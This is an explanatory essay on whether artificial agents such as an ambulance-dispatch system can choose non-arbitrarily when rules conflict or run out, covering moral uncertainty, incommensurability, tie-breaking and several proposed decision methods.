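# Whether artificial agents can make non-arbitrary moral decisions under uncertainty

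## How rules run out, and how an arbitrary choice differs from a random one

An artificial agent is a machine that selects actions itself, such as a route planner, a robot, or a language model (a program that learns from text to produce text) with tools that let it send messages and run other software. Its builders supply rules, goals or examples, which usually determine what it does. But in some cases the rules may not cover the situation or may conflict, or the choice may depend on a moral question that nobody is sure how to answer. The machine must still choose, because doing nothing also has consequences. The question is whether its choice can be principled, meaning that somebody could defend it with reasons, or must be arbitrary. This question draws on moral philosophy, the philosophy of law, decision theory and the engineering of automated systems.

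The problem of how to choose when the rules run out is older than computers. Medieval philosophers wondered how a creature could choose between two equally attractive things, and twentieth-century legal philosophers argued about what a judge does when the statute doesn't settle a case. Engineers met the problem later, as a practical one, because software that stops whenever the considerations balance is useless. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) describes the usual workaround in automated driving. The car's planner gives each possible path penalties for safety, comfort, progress, lane-centring and energy, multiplies each penalty by a weight, and takes the path with the lowest total, so it always selects a path. Engineers tune the weights on test scenarios until the car behaves reliably across road conditions, but Wang points out that nobody claims the weights express a defensible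 judgement about how to spread risk among the people on the road.

### One ambulance and two callers

Suppose a town has an artificial agent dispatch its ambulances, and only one is free. Ms Ito called at 9:00. She has fallen, cannot get up and has probably broken her hip. Mr Bell called at 9:10, short of breath, and the service's severity scale rates his case as slightly more serious than hers. Any delay in sending the ambulance makes things worse for both of them. The town told the agent to serve the sicker caller and to serve the earlier caller, but not which rule takes priority. The ambulance should go to Bell under the first rule and to Ito under the second.

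A human dispatcher could defend either rule. Going to the sicker caller tends to prevent the greater harm. Going to the earlier caller treats all callers alike, gives them little to gain by exaggerating, and respects the time a person has already spent on the floor. But the dispatcher might find it hard to say why one of these considerations should outweigh the others in this case.

Here two clear rules conflict. With small changes, the same call-out illustrates four other ways in which rules run out. Distinguishing them is useful because a solution to one often doesn't help with another.

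### Five kinds of gap

The most familiar problem with rules is that their wording does not settle every case. H. L. A. Hart, an English legal philosopher, illustrated this in 1958 with a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park, and developed the point in *The Concept of Law* (1961). The rule plainly excludes cars, but it is unclear whether it excludes bicycles, roller skates or a child's electric toy car. Hart argued that general words have a core of settled cases and a fringe of doubtful ones, a feature he called "open texture". Better drafting can move the fringe but not remove it. Because lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of facts, they have not fully decided what they want. When they banned vehicles, they wanted peace and quiet, but they did not consider whether to give up a little of it for a child's pleasure in a toy. A judge faced with the toy car has to make that decision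 for them, and Hart thought the judge exercises discretion in doing so, because the rule does not contain an answer. Ronald Dworkin replied that the principles behind the law usually do contain one, which would give judges much less freedom than Hart supposed.

"Sicker" has a fringe of this kind. It might mean the caller whose symptoms are worse now, or the caller who will go downhill faster without help. "Earlier" has one too, if Ito's first call dropped and she got through again at 9:12. No further fact about the callers will help the agent, because somebody has to settle what each word is for.

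Rules can also be clear but conflict, as the severity rule and the queue rule do. The instructions then lack a ranking or a set of weights, but the choice itself may still be easy. Wang's example is a choice between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake. Each option does better on one aim and worse on another, so an algorithm that discards an option only when another is better all round will keep both (engineers call the remaining options "Pareto optimal"), yet no sane person would hesitate. Similarly, if Bell's heart had stopped and Ito had sprained a wrist, the town's two rules would still conflict, but the answer would be obvious.

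Moral uncertainty, by contrast, is a condition of the chooser, who does not know which moral claims are true. It is easy to confuse with ignorance of the facts, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* illustrates with a case from Frank Jackson. Jill, a physician, is treating a patient's minor skin complaint. Drug A will very probably relieve it without curing it. Of drugs B and C, one will cure it completely and the other will kill the patient, but Jill doesn't know which. Suppose a cure is worth 100, relief 90 and death −100, and B and C are equally likely to be the cure. Then B is worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−100) = 0, C is worth the same, and A is worth 90. Jill should prescribe A, although she knows for certain that it is not the best drug. Her ignorance is serious, but no rule has run out, because she can still weight each outcome's value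 by its probability and choose the drug with the highest total.

The dispatch agent would be in Jill's position if it did not know whether Bell's breathlessness came from his heart or from a panic attack. Moral uncertainty can remain even after all such factual questions are answered. The agent might know both callers' prospects in full and still not know whether a slightly greater need outweighs ten minutes of waiting, or whether it matters that Bell, at forty, has more years to lose than Ito, at eighty. It might have a credence (a degree of belief from 0 to 1) of 0.6 in one answer and 0.4 in the other, but how it should use those numbers is much less settled than how Jill should use hers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is unclear how, if at all, expected utility theory, the method Jill's sum uses, extends to moral uncertainty. The sum needs a number for each option's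 choiceworthiness, meaning how strongly a moral theory favours it, and rival theories do not come with a common scale.

An exact tie involves no doubt of any kind. Suppose that Ito and Bell rang in the same second, with the same symptoms, at the same distance from the depot, and that no other difference between them matters morally. The reasons for going to each are then equally strong. Perfect ties between people are presumably rare, but ties in software are not, because software compares coarse summaries. Swanepoel and Corks (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Agency*, describe a common design, the ensemble, in which engineers train several neural networks differently for the same task and let each cast a vote. An ensemble with an odd number of networks cannot tie over whether a tumour is benign or cancerous, but it can tie when there are three or more possible answers, even with ten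 or more networks. Similarly, a severity scale with five levels would put many callers who are not equally ill on the same level, so a tied score does not prove that the reasons for going to each caller are equally strong.

The remaining gap is that some options cannot be ranked but are not tied either. The philosopher Ruth Chang sets out the standard test for such options in *Hard Choices* (2017). Someone tastes a lemon sorbet and a slice of apple pie and finds neither tastier than the other. To test whether they are equally tasty, enough whipped cream is added to make the pie definitely tastier than before. If the two desserts had been equal, the improved pie would have to be tastier than the sorbet. But the taster may find that it is not. In that case the original desserts were not equal, and since neither was better, none of the three familiar relations (better, worse, equal) holds between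 them.

This is the small-improvement test. It assumes that equally good options are interchangeable in any comparison, and it requires every comparison to use the same standard. The standard here is tastiness, so putting a banknote under the pie would not count as an improvement.

Philosophers use different names for such pairs. Wang, like many decision theorists, calls them incommensurable. Chang reserves "incommensurable" for things that no common unit measures, which can still be easy to rank. For example, a lifetime's achievement contributes more to a person's well-being than a slice of pie. She calls a pair like the sorbet and the pie "on a par". Wang's usage is more useful for questions about machines because it describes how whole options compare, regardless of their ingredients. A shopper may definitely prefer one bag of mixed fruit to another, even though apples and oranges differ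 in kind.

We can apply the test to the ambulance case. A dispatcher has weighed Ito's ten extra minutes on the floor against Bell's slightly worse condition and finds neither claim stronger. Suppose Ito had called one minute earlier, at 8:59. If the claims had been equal, that minute would decide the matter in her favour, but it is hard to believe that one minute does so.

This test separates incommensurable options from equal ones, but it does much less to separate them from options that the chooser cannot rank for lack of knowledge. A dispatcher who is very unsure which option is better will also be unmoved by a one-minute difference. Chang answers that a person in normal working order is the authority on what tastes better to her right now, so ignorance has little role in the dessert case. Nobody has that authority over whose claim to an ambulance is stronger. For such cases, Chang appeals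 to practical certainty. She argues that a person can be sure enough to act on the view that neither option is better and that they are not equal, just as she can be sure enough that she switched off the kitchen light not to go back and check. Chang grants that such certainty is harder to reach when the stakes are higher, as they are in dispatch, where lives are at risk.

Wang reports that most philosophers in the field accept that some choices are hard for reasons other than ignorance. Their best-known example is Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose between joining the Free French and staying with his mother. He could have known exactly what each course would achieve and still have found neither better. A minority holds that such choices are hard only because the chooser does not know enough. Examining a machine's internal signals will not settle this disagreement. Wang notes that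 if a system splits its probability evenly between two actions, the split fits a tie, plain uncertainty and incommensurability equally well.

These problems need different repairs. A definition closes a gap in the wording, and a ranking of the rules settles a conflict between them. If anything reduces moral uncertainty, it is better moral argument. A tie needs only a tie-breaker. Incommensurability can remain after all these repairs. Wang imagines a panel of ethicists who agree, with complete confidence, on every value at stake and also agree that no single set of weights for those values is correct. They have nothing left to find out, but the choice is still open. A definition or ranking may also only move the problem elsewhere, if the person who wrote it had no reason to choose it over another.

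### Arbitrary choices and random choices

Swanepoel and Corks sort the methods engineers use to break ties into four families: logic, mathematics, arbitrary factors and randomness. For example, an ensemble of networks might split its votes on a photograph evenly between "dog" and "cat". The software can answer "dog" because dogs were more common in the training images, or it can do further arithmetic, such as averaging how confident each network was in its vote. If the tie remains, the software can favour the tied network with the lowest number in the program's internal list, which Swanepoel and Corks call arbitrary tie-breaking. Or it can generate a random number for each tied network and choose the network with the lowest, which they call random. They distinguish the two by predictability, because only list order always gives the same result when the same tie recurs.

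People who call a decision arbitrary usually mean that it was made without a reason, not that it was random. A landlord who turns away every applicant whose surname begins with a vowel is predictable but arbitrary, because he has no reason for what he does. Two kinds of reason can support a choice. An option-level reason favours one option over its rivals, for example that Bell is sicker. A procedure-level reason favours a way of choosing, whichever option it yields: a queue is hard to cheat, and a draw gives both callers the same chance. A choice is arbitrary if it has neither kind of reason behind it, and random if a chance process produces it, whether or not anyone had a reason to use chance. A choice can therefore be only arbitrary, only random, both, or neither.

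| | A reason supports the choice | No reason supports the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Chance settles it | Two patients have equal claims to one kidney, and the hospital holds a fair draw | Two scores lie so close together that a stray fluctuation decides which is higher |
| A fixed process settles it | The hospital ranks patients by medical need | Software takes whichever item comes first in its list |

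The fair draw has no option-level reason, because nothing favours the winner over the loser. It does have a procedure-level reason, because it gives them an equal chance, so it meets only one of the two conditions for an arbitrary choice. A lottery is a random choice of this kind, made on purpose and with probabilities that the chooser has fixed and can defend.

A choice settled by a stray fluctuation is random, but it differs from a lottery because no one decided to leave it to chance and no one could say what the odds were. Large computations divide their sums among many processors, so the order of the additions can vary from one run to the next, and rounding can then change the last digit of a score. If Ito's and Bell's scores differ only in that digit, rounding determines which of them gets the ambulance.

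Ranking by need seems the safest entry in the table because it gives a reason for each decision, such as that this patient goes first because she is sicker. But there may be no such reason for the exact rule that produces the ranking. Wang describes research by Bertsimas and colleagues, who used a simulation of liver transplants in the United States to compare hundreds of allocation rules. One candidate rule takes each patient's medical urgency, subtracts a fixed penalty for distance from the donor's hospital, and ranks everyone in the country by the result. Once officials fix the size of the penalty, the rule yields a single ranking for every liver. The researchers could discard the rules that did worse on every measure. Among the rest, improving one measure, such as total deaths, worsened another, such as equal access between regions, and the researchers left that choice to the policy community.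 Suppose the officials have no reason to prefer one surviving penalty to another and just pick one. Every allocation will still have an option-level reason (she is more urgent, he is too far away), but there will be no reason for weighing urgency against distance with that penalty rather than another surviving one. The same may be true of the weights in the automated car.

The first-item rule is the most instructive entry in the table because its place there can change with circumstances. If the list is in order of arrival, taking the first item amounts to a queue, which can be defended. If the list is alphabetical, the same code favours people called Abbott year after year. The programmer might still argue that the rule is fast and that an inspector can rerun any past decision and get the same result. That is a procedure-level reason, and it may be enough for photographs of dogs. It seems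 too weak for callers, because a recorded random draw is nearly as quick and just as open to inspection, and it does not put the same people last every time. It is easy to have some reason for a rule, and much of the dispute about machines is over how good a procedure-level reason has to be when the decision affects people.

Everything a machine does has an explanation, so having one does not save the list rule from being arbitrary. Stone (2014) observes in *Non-Reasoned Decision-Making* that all human behaviour also has causes, which people can usually, though not always, describe as reasons. When a person's reasons fail to single out an option, Stone says she can pick, randomise, defer or judge. Machines can also defer, which means handing the decision to someone else or waiting for guidance. Swanepoel and Corks mention neural networks of the 1970s that returned an error when the votes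 tied. Critics objected within two years, and designers now treat tie-breaking steps as a core part of such systems. A dispatch agent that returned an error whenever two callers matched would leave an ambulance idle, at least until a human looked at the screen.

### Picking and choosing

Picking means taking one option with no preference between it and the others. The traditional example of a creature that cannot pick is Buridan's ass, a donkey that starves midway between two equal bales of hay because it has no reason to prefer one. The donkey is named after Jean Buridan, a philosopher in fourteenth-century Paris, but does not appear in his surviving works. Nicholas Rescher, in "Choice without Preference" (1960), traced the puzzle to Greek and Arabic versions, including one about a hungry man and two equally good dates, and argued that random selection is the reasonable response to symmetrical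 preferences. In terms of the two levels, the donkey is waiting for an option-level reason that does not exist, when its reason to eat is enough for it to eat from either bale.

Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser named the missing skill "picking" in "Picking and Choosing" (1977). By their definition, quoted in Sunstein's *Picking vs. Choosing*, people choose when differences in their preferences determine which alternative they take. People pick when they are indifferent between the alternatives but would still rather have one of them than none. Formal theories of decision had long included indifference, but mainly to complete an ordering when preference left some pairs of options unranked. Ullmann-Margalit and Morgenbesser complain in the essay's opening, in Social Research's *Rationality, Choice, and Morality* (1978), that theorists usually take indifference no further. Treating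 every unranked pair as a case of indifference also classes the sorbet and the pie as equals, which the small-improvement test shows they are not.

Picking is common even though identical options are rare. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of Ullmann-Margalit's essays explains that a shopper may know the differences between two tins of soup and find them irrelevant to the tins' value, or she may not know the differences. Either way, her reasons favor neither tin. People often respond by deciding how to decide, for instance by always taking the left-hand tin, so a pick can follow a fixed habit and need not be random. Stone (2011), in *The Concept of Picking*, separates picking from selection by a formal lottery such as a coin toss. The picker relies on some causal process, of whatever kind, that has nothing to do with reasons.

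Picking a tin this way is harmless. The shopper loses nothing whichever tin she takes, looking for a reason to prefer one would take more effort than it is worth, and leaving the other on the shelf wrongs no one. Sunstein, who has applied the idea to public policy, praises picking on similar grounds. He says it is easier and simpler than choosing, and that officials should sometimes do it too.

Suppose, though, that Ito and Bell tie exactly, and the dispatch agent sends the ambulance to Ito because her record happened to load first. Holding the ambulance back until some difference turned up would have repeated the donkey's mistake and delayed help to the callers. The agent also passed over no better option, since the reasons for each were equal, but many people would still object to its choice.

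The higher stakes can be only part of the reason why an arbitrary choice between two callers is more troubling than one between two tins of soup. If Bell needed an antidote and the crew carried two identical vials, his life would depend on their using one, but they could grab either without a second thought. With two callers, the choice imposes a loss on one person and spares the other. Bell can ask why he is the one who waits, and he has no cause to accept "her record loaded first" as an answer. Repetition makes matters worse. A shopper who always reaches for the left-hand tin wrongs no one, but a loading order that governs every call in the town can push the same sort of caller to the back thousands of times before anybody notices.

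The tie-breaker in a dispatch system is a standing policy from the day the town installs it. One could object that Bell waits just as long whether a fair draw or a loading order passed him over, so asking for a better procedure is only asking for consolation. That objection has some force in a single, truly symmetrical case, but it is weaker against a standing policy. Stone's conclusion about people applies here. Picking and choosing need different kinds of justification, and each is as desirable as the other under the right circumstances. A decision between two patients may be the wrong circumstance for picking, even if their claims match exactly.

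The worry also arises when options are not tied. Wang finds it entirely appropriate to pick between a holiday in Lisbon and one in Barcelona when neither is better and they are not equal, but thinks that tossing a coin would often seem unfitting for Sartre's student. The original choice between Ito and Bell, where one man is slightly sicker and the other has waited longer, is surely closer to the student's choice than to the choice of holiday.

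There are five competing views on what should happen at this point. The first is that the machine can calculate with its moral uncertainty, giving each moral theory a credence and taking the option that does best across all of them. The second is that a fair lottery between the callers can itself be the principled choice. The third, which Chang's work supports, is that some choices need a person's commitment, an act of will that creates a new reason for one of two options on a par. The fourth, which is more sweeping, is that machines don't decide for reasons, so whatever the dispatch agent does with the ambulance has only causes. The fifth is that the people who live under the agent's decisions must authorise how it fills the gaps, however good its method.

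## The view that a machine can calculate with its moral uncertainty

A dispatch agent with credences in several moral theories could treat its moral uncertainty much as it treats uncertainty about Bell's diagnosis. Kyle Bogosian proposed in 2017 that engineers should build machines with this kind of moral uncertainty. *Towards Theory-based Moral AI* (2023) sets out two of his reasons. The first is that moral disagreement makes it hard for engineers, policymakers and philosophers to cooperate. The second is that when people hold many different moral theories, a machine that follows only one is unlikely to be following the right one. Training the machine on examples of human judgement would not avoid the difficulty, because people disagree about the divisive examples too.

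The philosophy behind the proposal is both old and new. Catholic theologians from the sixteenth century to the eighteenth argued over what to do when authorities disagreed on a moral question. Modern philosophers neglected the subject, and MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, counted one earlier modern book and fewer than twenty articles that dealt with it at length. MacAskill and colleagues ask what a rational and morally conscientious person would prefer, given her options and her beliefs. They think there is something to be said against an option that every theory she takes seriously forbids, when all of them permit another, even if the forbidden option happens to be right. (Some philosophers deny that moral uncertainty has any bearing on what a person ought to do.)

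This approach is attractive because it could give a machine reasons at both levels. The moral views supply option-level reasons for going to Ito or to Bell, and the argument for giving each view its due weight supplies a procedure-level reason. Inspectors could also see which numbers produced a decision and ask the builders to defend those numbers.

### The sum and its simplest rivals

The rule that MacAskill and colleagues defend as the default is to maximise expected choiceworthiness. For each option, the agent multiplies each theory's choiceworthiness score by its credence in that theory and adds up the results:

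expected choiceworthiness of A = (credence in theory 1 × score of A on theory 1) + (credence in theory 2 × score of A on theory 2) + …

This has the same form as Jill's sum over the three drugs, with moral theories in place of possible outcomes.

Suppose the dispatch agent gives some credence to each of three views. On the queue view, whoever called first has the stronger claim. On the harm view, the ambulance should prevent the greater harm. On the years view, it should go to the patient with more years of life to lose.

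| View | Credence | X: send the ambulance to Ito | Y: send it to Bell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queue | 0.40 | 10 | 0 |
| Harm | 0.35 | 0 | 12 |
| Years | 0.25 | 0 | 8 |

Option X scores 0.4 × 10 = 4. Option Y scores 0.35 × 12 + 0.25 × 8 = 6.2, so the ambulance goes to Bell.

Under a simpler rule, which philosophers call "my favourite theory", the agent follows whichever theory it finds most credible. In this case that is the queue view, so the ambulance goes to Ito. The agent never has to compare scores across theories, but it ignores the theories that hold the other 60 per cent of its credence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the danger with a person who could benefit a human very slightly by doing massive harm to members of another species. Even if the most probable theory favours doing so, it seems reckless to disregard a substantial chance that the act is deeply wrong.

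The favourite theory also depends on how the builders count theories. If they treat the harm view and the years view, which both favour Bell, as versions of one view, that view has a credence of 0.6 and becomes the favourite. If they count every small variation as a separate theory, the favourite may have a credence below 1 per cent. Gustafsson, who defended the rule with Torpman in 2014, abandoned it in 2022 because it can recommend a series of choices that is worse in expectation than an available alternative on every theory the agent takes seriously.

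The agent could instead choose the option most likely to be right, which is Bell, by 0.6 to 0.4. But this rule leaves out how wrong the other option would be. Suppose one act has a 51 per cent chance of being slightly wrong and another has a 49 per cent chance of being an atrocity, and each is otherwise fine. The second act is more likely to be right, yet the first is plainly the better choice. Examples like this are the best argument for the sum, because it includes how serious a possible wrong is as well as how likely it is.

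### The exchange rate between theories

To count the size of a wrong, though, the agent needs to know how a 10 on the queue view compares with a 12 on the harm view. If the builders triple every score on the queue view, the options keep the same order and the gaps between them keep the same proportions. But X now scores 0.4 × 30 = 12 against 6.2 for Y, and the ambulance goes to Ito. Any multiplier above 1.55 has the same effect.

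MacAskill and colleagues describe theories of this kind as having an interval scale. In Celsius, for example, a rise of ten degrees is twice a rise of five, but the size of a degree and the position of zero are conventions. An interval scale determines how the gaps within one theory compare with each other, but not how they compare with the gaps in another theory. Some philosophers conclude that gaps in different theories cannot be compared, and that a morally uncertain person must fall back on a rule such as following their favourite theory.

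Others look for points on which the theories agree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the case of someone undecided between maximising welfare and maximising a mixture of welfare and beauty. She is sure that welfare matters and unsure only about beauty, so she can reasonably treat a unit of welfare as worth the same on both theories. The harm view and the years view might share a unit in this way, since both concern what a patient stands to lose. But the queue view concerns treating callers alike, and a quantity that it shares with either of the others is hard to find.

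A bolder proposal is that every moral theory places options on a single scale of choiceworthiness. The town would then have to ask whether the correct theory is the queue view with a top score of 10 or the same view with a top score of 30. But the two versions agree about every possible case, so it is hard to imagine what evidence could support one over the other.

The remaining strategy is to give every theory influence in proportion to its credence, without looking for the true exchange rate. Lockhart proposed rescaling the theories in each decision so that the range between best and worst scores is the same for all of them. With only two options, Bell then wins by 0.6 to 0.4, even if the queue view's scores are tripled. But these figures are just the credences on each side, so the result is the same as choosing the option most likely to be right. Equalising the ranges makes Bell the choice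 again by discarding the information about stakes that was the sum's advantage. Because the method rescales the theories for each decision, it can also produce a series of choices that is worse than an available alternative by every theory's ranking.

In variance voting, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord therefore rescale the theories' scores to have equal variance over all possible options, instead of over those in a single decision. Variance is the average squared distance of a theory's scores from their mean. A choice with unusually high stakes on one theory can still carry extra weight, because the rescaling is the same for every decision. But there are infinitely many possible options, so somebody has to decide how heavily each kind counts towards the variance. If cases involving queues count for more, the queue view's scores will spread more widely, and the rescaling will shrink each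 of them more. According to the encyclopedia, it is doubtful that there is a principled, non-arbitrary way to settle this.

Nick Bostrom suggested in 2009 imagining the theories as parties in a parliament, with seats in proportion to credence. Delegates trade votes, giving way on questions that matter little under their theory in return for support on questions that matter more. To keep a bare majority from deciding every question, the delegates bargain as if each option's chance of winning equalled its share of the vote, although the option with the most votes always wins. If the ambulance call is the only question, the delegates have nothing to trade, and Bell wins with 60 of the 100 seats.

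Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt developed the idea using the mathematics of bargaining. For each theory, their method measures how much better each option is than the outcome if bargaining fails. It raises each of these gains to the power of the credence in that theory, multiplies the results for each option, and ranks the options by the product. Tripling a theory's scores triples its gains from every option, so the ranking stays the same.

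But the method's result depends on how each view scores what happens if the views fail to agree. Suppose the ambulance would then stay at the depot, which scores −1 on the queue view, since nobody jumps the queue, and −60 on the other two. The gains from going to Ito are 11, 60 and 60, and the gains from going to Bell are 1, 72 and 68. If the agent must choose one caller or the other, the products are about 30 for Ito and 13 for Bell, so it goes to Ito. If the depot scores −50 on the queue view, the products become 60 for Ito and 61 for Bell, so it goes to Bell. The builders therefore have to score an outcome that nobody wants, even though they no longer need an exchange rate.

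Many theories do not supply such numbers. Kantian ethics sorts acts into those that violate a principle and those that don't, and it does not make murder ten times as wrong as lying. If a theory at least ranks the options, the agent can treat its ranking as a ballot and use a voting rule. But a theory on which some options are incommensurable yields only an incomplete ranking, and MacAskill and colleagues point out that no list of scores can represent it. If the agent has some credence in the view that Ito's and Bell's claims are incommensurable, the builders could include that view in the sum only by replacing it with one that ranks the two claims or ties them. So even a perfect exchange rate would help only with uncertainty between theories that can rank the callers.

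### Small credences and vast stakes

If a moral theory assigns large enough values, it can determine the result of the credence-weighted sum even when the agent gives the theory almost no credence. Philosophers call this problem fanaticism. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) illustrates it with a small firefighting robot in a corridor between two rooms, with time for only one of them. A person has collapsed in the burning room on the right. Four people live in the room on the left, and there is an even chance that they are at home, so going left saves two people on average.

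The robot's utilitarian theory, which counts expected lives, scores the left room −1 and the right room −2. Its deontological theory, which judges acts by duties, includes a nearly absolute duty to rescue a person in plain danger, and it scores the left room −10,000 and the right room −1,000. The robot has a credence of 0.99 in the utilitarian theory and 0.01 in the deontological one. The totals are:

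- left room: 0.99 × (−1) + 0.01 × (−10,000) = −100.99
- right room: 0.99 × (−2) + 0.01 × (−1,000) = −11.98

The robot goes right, even though the theory in which it has 99 per cent credence contributed less than two points to either total. Szabo and colleagues prove that maximising expected choiceworthiness is fanatical to the greatest possible degree on their definition. A theory can dominate the decision however little credence the robot has in it.

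They propose two replacements. One trims the most extreme scores before averaging. The other chooses the option with the highest median score, weighted by credence, which they prove is not fanatical at all. In the robot's case, the medians are −1 for the left room and −2 for the right, so it goes left. In the ambulance case, they are 0 for Ito and 8 for Bell, however far the builders inflate the queue view's scores. But the median does badly in the case that motivated the sum. If one act has a 49 per cent chance of being an atrocity and is otherwise fine, and another has a 51 per cent chance of being slightly wrong, the first has the higher median score, so the rule recommends risking the atrocity.

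Equalising the theories' spreads would also limit the deontological theory's influence, since each theory's gap between the rooms would then count equally before weighting. Szabo and colleagues object that this discards what the large numbers represent. International law forbids torture whatever the consequences, and a method that shrinks this prohibition to the size of an ordinary preference changes its content. Defenders of the sum therefore face a dilemma, because a theory with extreme stakes can dominate if theories keep their stakes, but rescaling them removes much of what made hedging attractive.

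One response is to accept fanaticism, since it is not peculiar to moral uncertainty. Anyone who maximises expected value and thinks value has no upper limit will sometimes stake everything on a tiny chance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains why the usual remedies are unattractive. Ignoring small chances requires an arbitrary threshold, and small risks add up over many decisions, as they would for a machine that handles thousands of calls. If value has a ceiling, saving a person can count for less because others have already been saved.

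A positive argument also supports taking long shots. Suppose a machine can either benefit one person for certain, drawn at random from a million, or take a one-in-a-million chance of giving all of them a slightly larger benefit. Each person has the same chance of benefiting either way but would get more from the gamble, so the gamble looks better for everybody, even though it will almost certainly help no one.

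This argument is stronger for known odds than for moral theories. The one-in-a-million chance could come from a well-understood mechanism, but the robot's credence of 0.01 is a rough guess, and −10,000 is a guess about how to express a near-absolute duty as a number. A person could accept long shots in medicine and still refuse to let the product of those two guesses decide who gets rescued.

### What engineers have built

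Bogosian's proposal came without algorithms or experiments. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2020) was among the first papers to provide them. Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to maximize reward. Ecoffet and Lehman replaced the single reward with a separate choiceworthiness score for each moral theory. Philosophers usually discuss whole options, but a learning agent takes small steps that affect which choices it will face later. So for each theory, the agent estimates how much choiceworthiness would follow from each step, assuming it continues to act on the compromise between theories. The designer fixes the credences in advance, using their own beliefs or a survey.

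They tested two ways of reaching the compromise. In Nash voting, a separate learning program represents each theory and has a limited number of votes to cast for or against actions over an episode. The agent weights each program's votes by its credence in that theory, and the programs train against one another until, ideally, none could do better by voting differently. In variance voting, the agent divides each theory's estimates by their typical spread, weights them by credence, and adds them up.

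The tests used small grids based on the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will hit several people unless the agent diverts it towards one bystander. Fewer people harmed is better under the utilitarian theory, while only harm that the agent causes counts under the deontological theory. Under Nash voting, the agent followed whichever theory had the higher credence, whether the trolley threatened two people or many. Each program had only one decision to influence, so it used its whole voting budget however little was at stake. When the agent faced two dilemmas in a row without knowing the stakes of the second, the programs learned to save votes, and the number of people began to affect the decision. Under variance voting, the number affected the decision in both setups.

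In another grid, the agent could push a large man onto the track, divert the trolley towards two people, or do nothing and let it hit a larger group. The utilitarian scores are −1 for pushing, −2 for diverting and minus the size of the group for doing nothing. The deontological scores are −4, −1 and 0. Diverting is a compromise that avoids the worst result on both theories, but apart from minor artefacts, the agent never diverted the trolley under Nash voting. Under variance voting, it did so when the credences were close. For a single-step choice with ten people in the group and equal credences, the rescaled totals under variance voting are about −0.27 for pushing, 0.49 for diverting and −0.21 for doing nothing.

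Variance voting also has a weakness. Ecoffet and Lehman added a button that would harm a vast number of people, with a score of −300 on the utilitarian theory and −10 on the deontological one. Neither theory would favour pressing it, but adding it widened the spread of the utilitarian scores much more than that of the deontological ones, so rescaling shrank the utilitarian preference for saving the group. In many cases the agent switched from diverting the trolley to doing nothing, while Nash voting was unaffected.

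The same thing happens in the ambulance case if the agent rescales each view over the available options. When the only options are Ito and Bell, giving the views equal spreads favours Bell. Suppose the agent may also leave the ambulance at the depot, which the three views score at −1, −60 and −60. The scores under the harm and years views then spread much more widely. After rescaling, the case for Ito over Bell is about 0.81, against 0.20 for Bell over Ito, so the agent sends the ambulance to Ito because of an added option that every view ranks last.

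No voting rule of this type can avoid all such problems. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that when there are three or more options, any rule that involves no chance, respects unanimous preferences and ignores irrelevant alternatives must let one voter decide everything. Variance voting respects unanimity but gives up the protection against irrelevant alternatives. Ecoffet and Lehman suspect, without a proof, that Nash voting keeps that protection but gives up unanimity. Following the favourite theory lets one theory decide everything. They conclude that the right compromise may depend on the application, so builders have to choose which flaw to accept.

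These experiments show that an agent can learn to act on several theories at once, but the experimenters supplied the scores and the worlds were tiny. Their version of variance voting counts the options in the situations that the agent actually meets. This is practical, but it makes the exchange rate between theories depend on where the agent works. Two towns could install agents with the same theories, scores and credences but get different decisions about identical callers because the towns' emergencies differ.

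In 2021, Martinho, Kroesen and Chorus obtained the inputs differently, using a latent class choice model. This statistical technique looks for a small number of groups whose members make similar choices and estimates what each group cares about. The groups stand in for moral theories, and their sizes can serve as the machine's credences. The researchers compared a morally uncertain system with a morally certain one in an imagined society where AI systems choose public policies, and found cases in which the two chose differently. This method draws the credences from people's choices rather than the designer's opinion. But a group's size only measures how many people hold a view, and a popular view may be mistaken. Combining people's preferences raises the question of who has the authority to decide, as well as what is true.

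*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Dennis and colleagues, 2025) describes a planner that works without credences or a common scale. It uses hypothetical retrospection, a procedure from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. The decision-maker imagines looking back from each possible outcome and asks whether the decision was defensible given what she knew at the time. Suppose a company can either make a beauty product or research a drug with an even chance of saving lives. If it makes the beauty product, it will have cause to regret the chance it missed. If it researches the drug and fails, it can still defend the decision, because it accepted that risk for a good reason. *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* (2023) applied the procedure to single actions, and the 2025 planner extends it to whole plans.

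The test case is familiar in machine ethics. Hal, a diabetic, has lost his insulin through no fault of his own and could take some from his neighbour Carla's house without her permission. In the simplest version, his next delivery is two hours away and he has a 0.6 chance of dying in each hour that he waits, so he has a 0.84 chance of dying if he waits for it. If he steals, both live with probability 0.6, only Hal dies with probability 0.15, only Carla dies with probability 0.15, and both die with probability 0.1. If each death has a utility of −10, waiting has an expected utility of −8.4 and stealing has an expected utility of −5.

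The planner treats an outcome as indefensible on a theory if a rival plan could have led to a better outcome on that theory and had better prospects from the start. On the utilitarian theory, waiting is indefensible if Hal dies, which has a probability of 0.84. On a theory that forbids all stealing, stealing is indefensible whatever happens, so the probability is 1. If the two theories have equal rank, the planner chooses the plan less likely to be indefensible, so Hal should wait, although waiting raises his chance of dying from 0.25 to 0.84.

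In the larger experiment, Hal has 200 minutes to survive, may get caught on the way and can leave money for Carla. When the planner ranks his welfare and hers equally, it has him steal, with an indefensibility figure of 0.109. If Carla's welfare ranks first, he must stay at home, because no risk to her is acceptable. Adding an absolute rule against stealing, at equal rank, does not change the plan but raises the figure to 0.237. In another run, which replaces the absolute rule with one that allows stealing with compensation, Hal leaves the larger sum of money and the figure is 0.147. Kolker and colleagues treat this as a partial recovery, but the same run also ranks Carla's welfare below Hal's, so compensation may not explain the whole drop.

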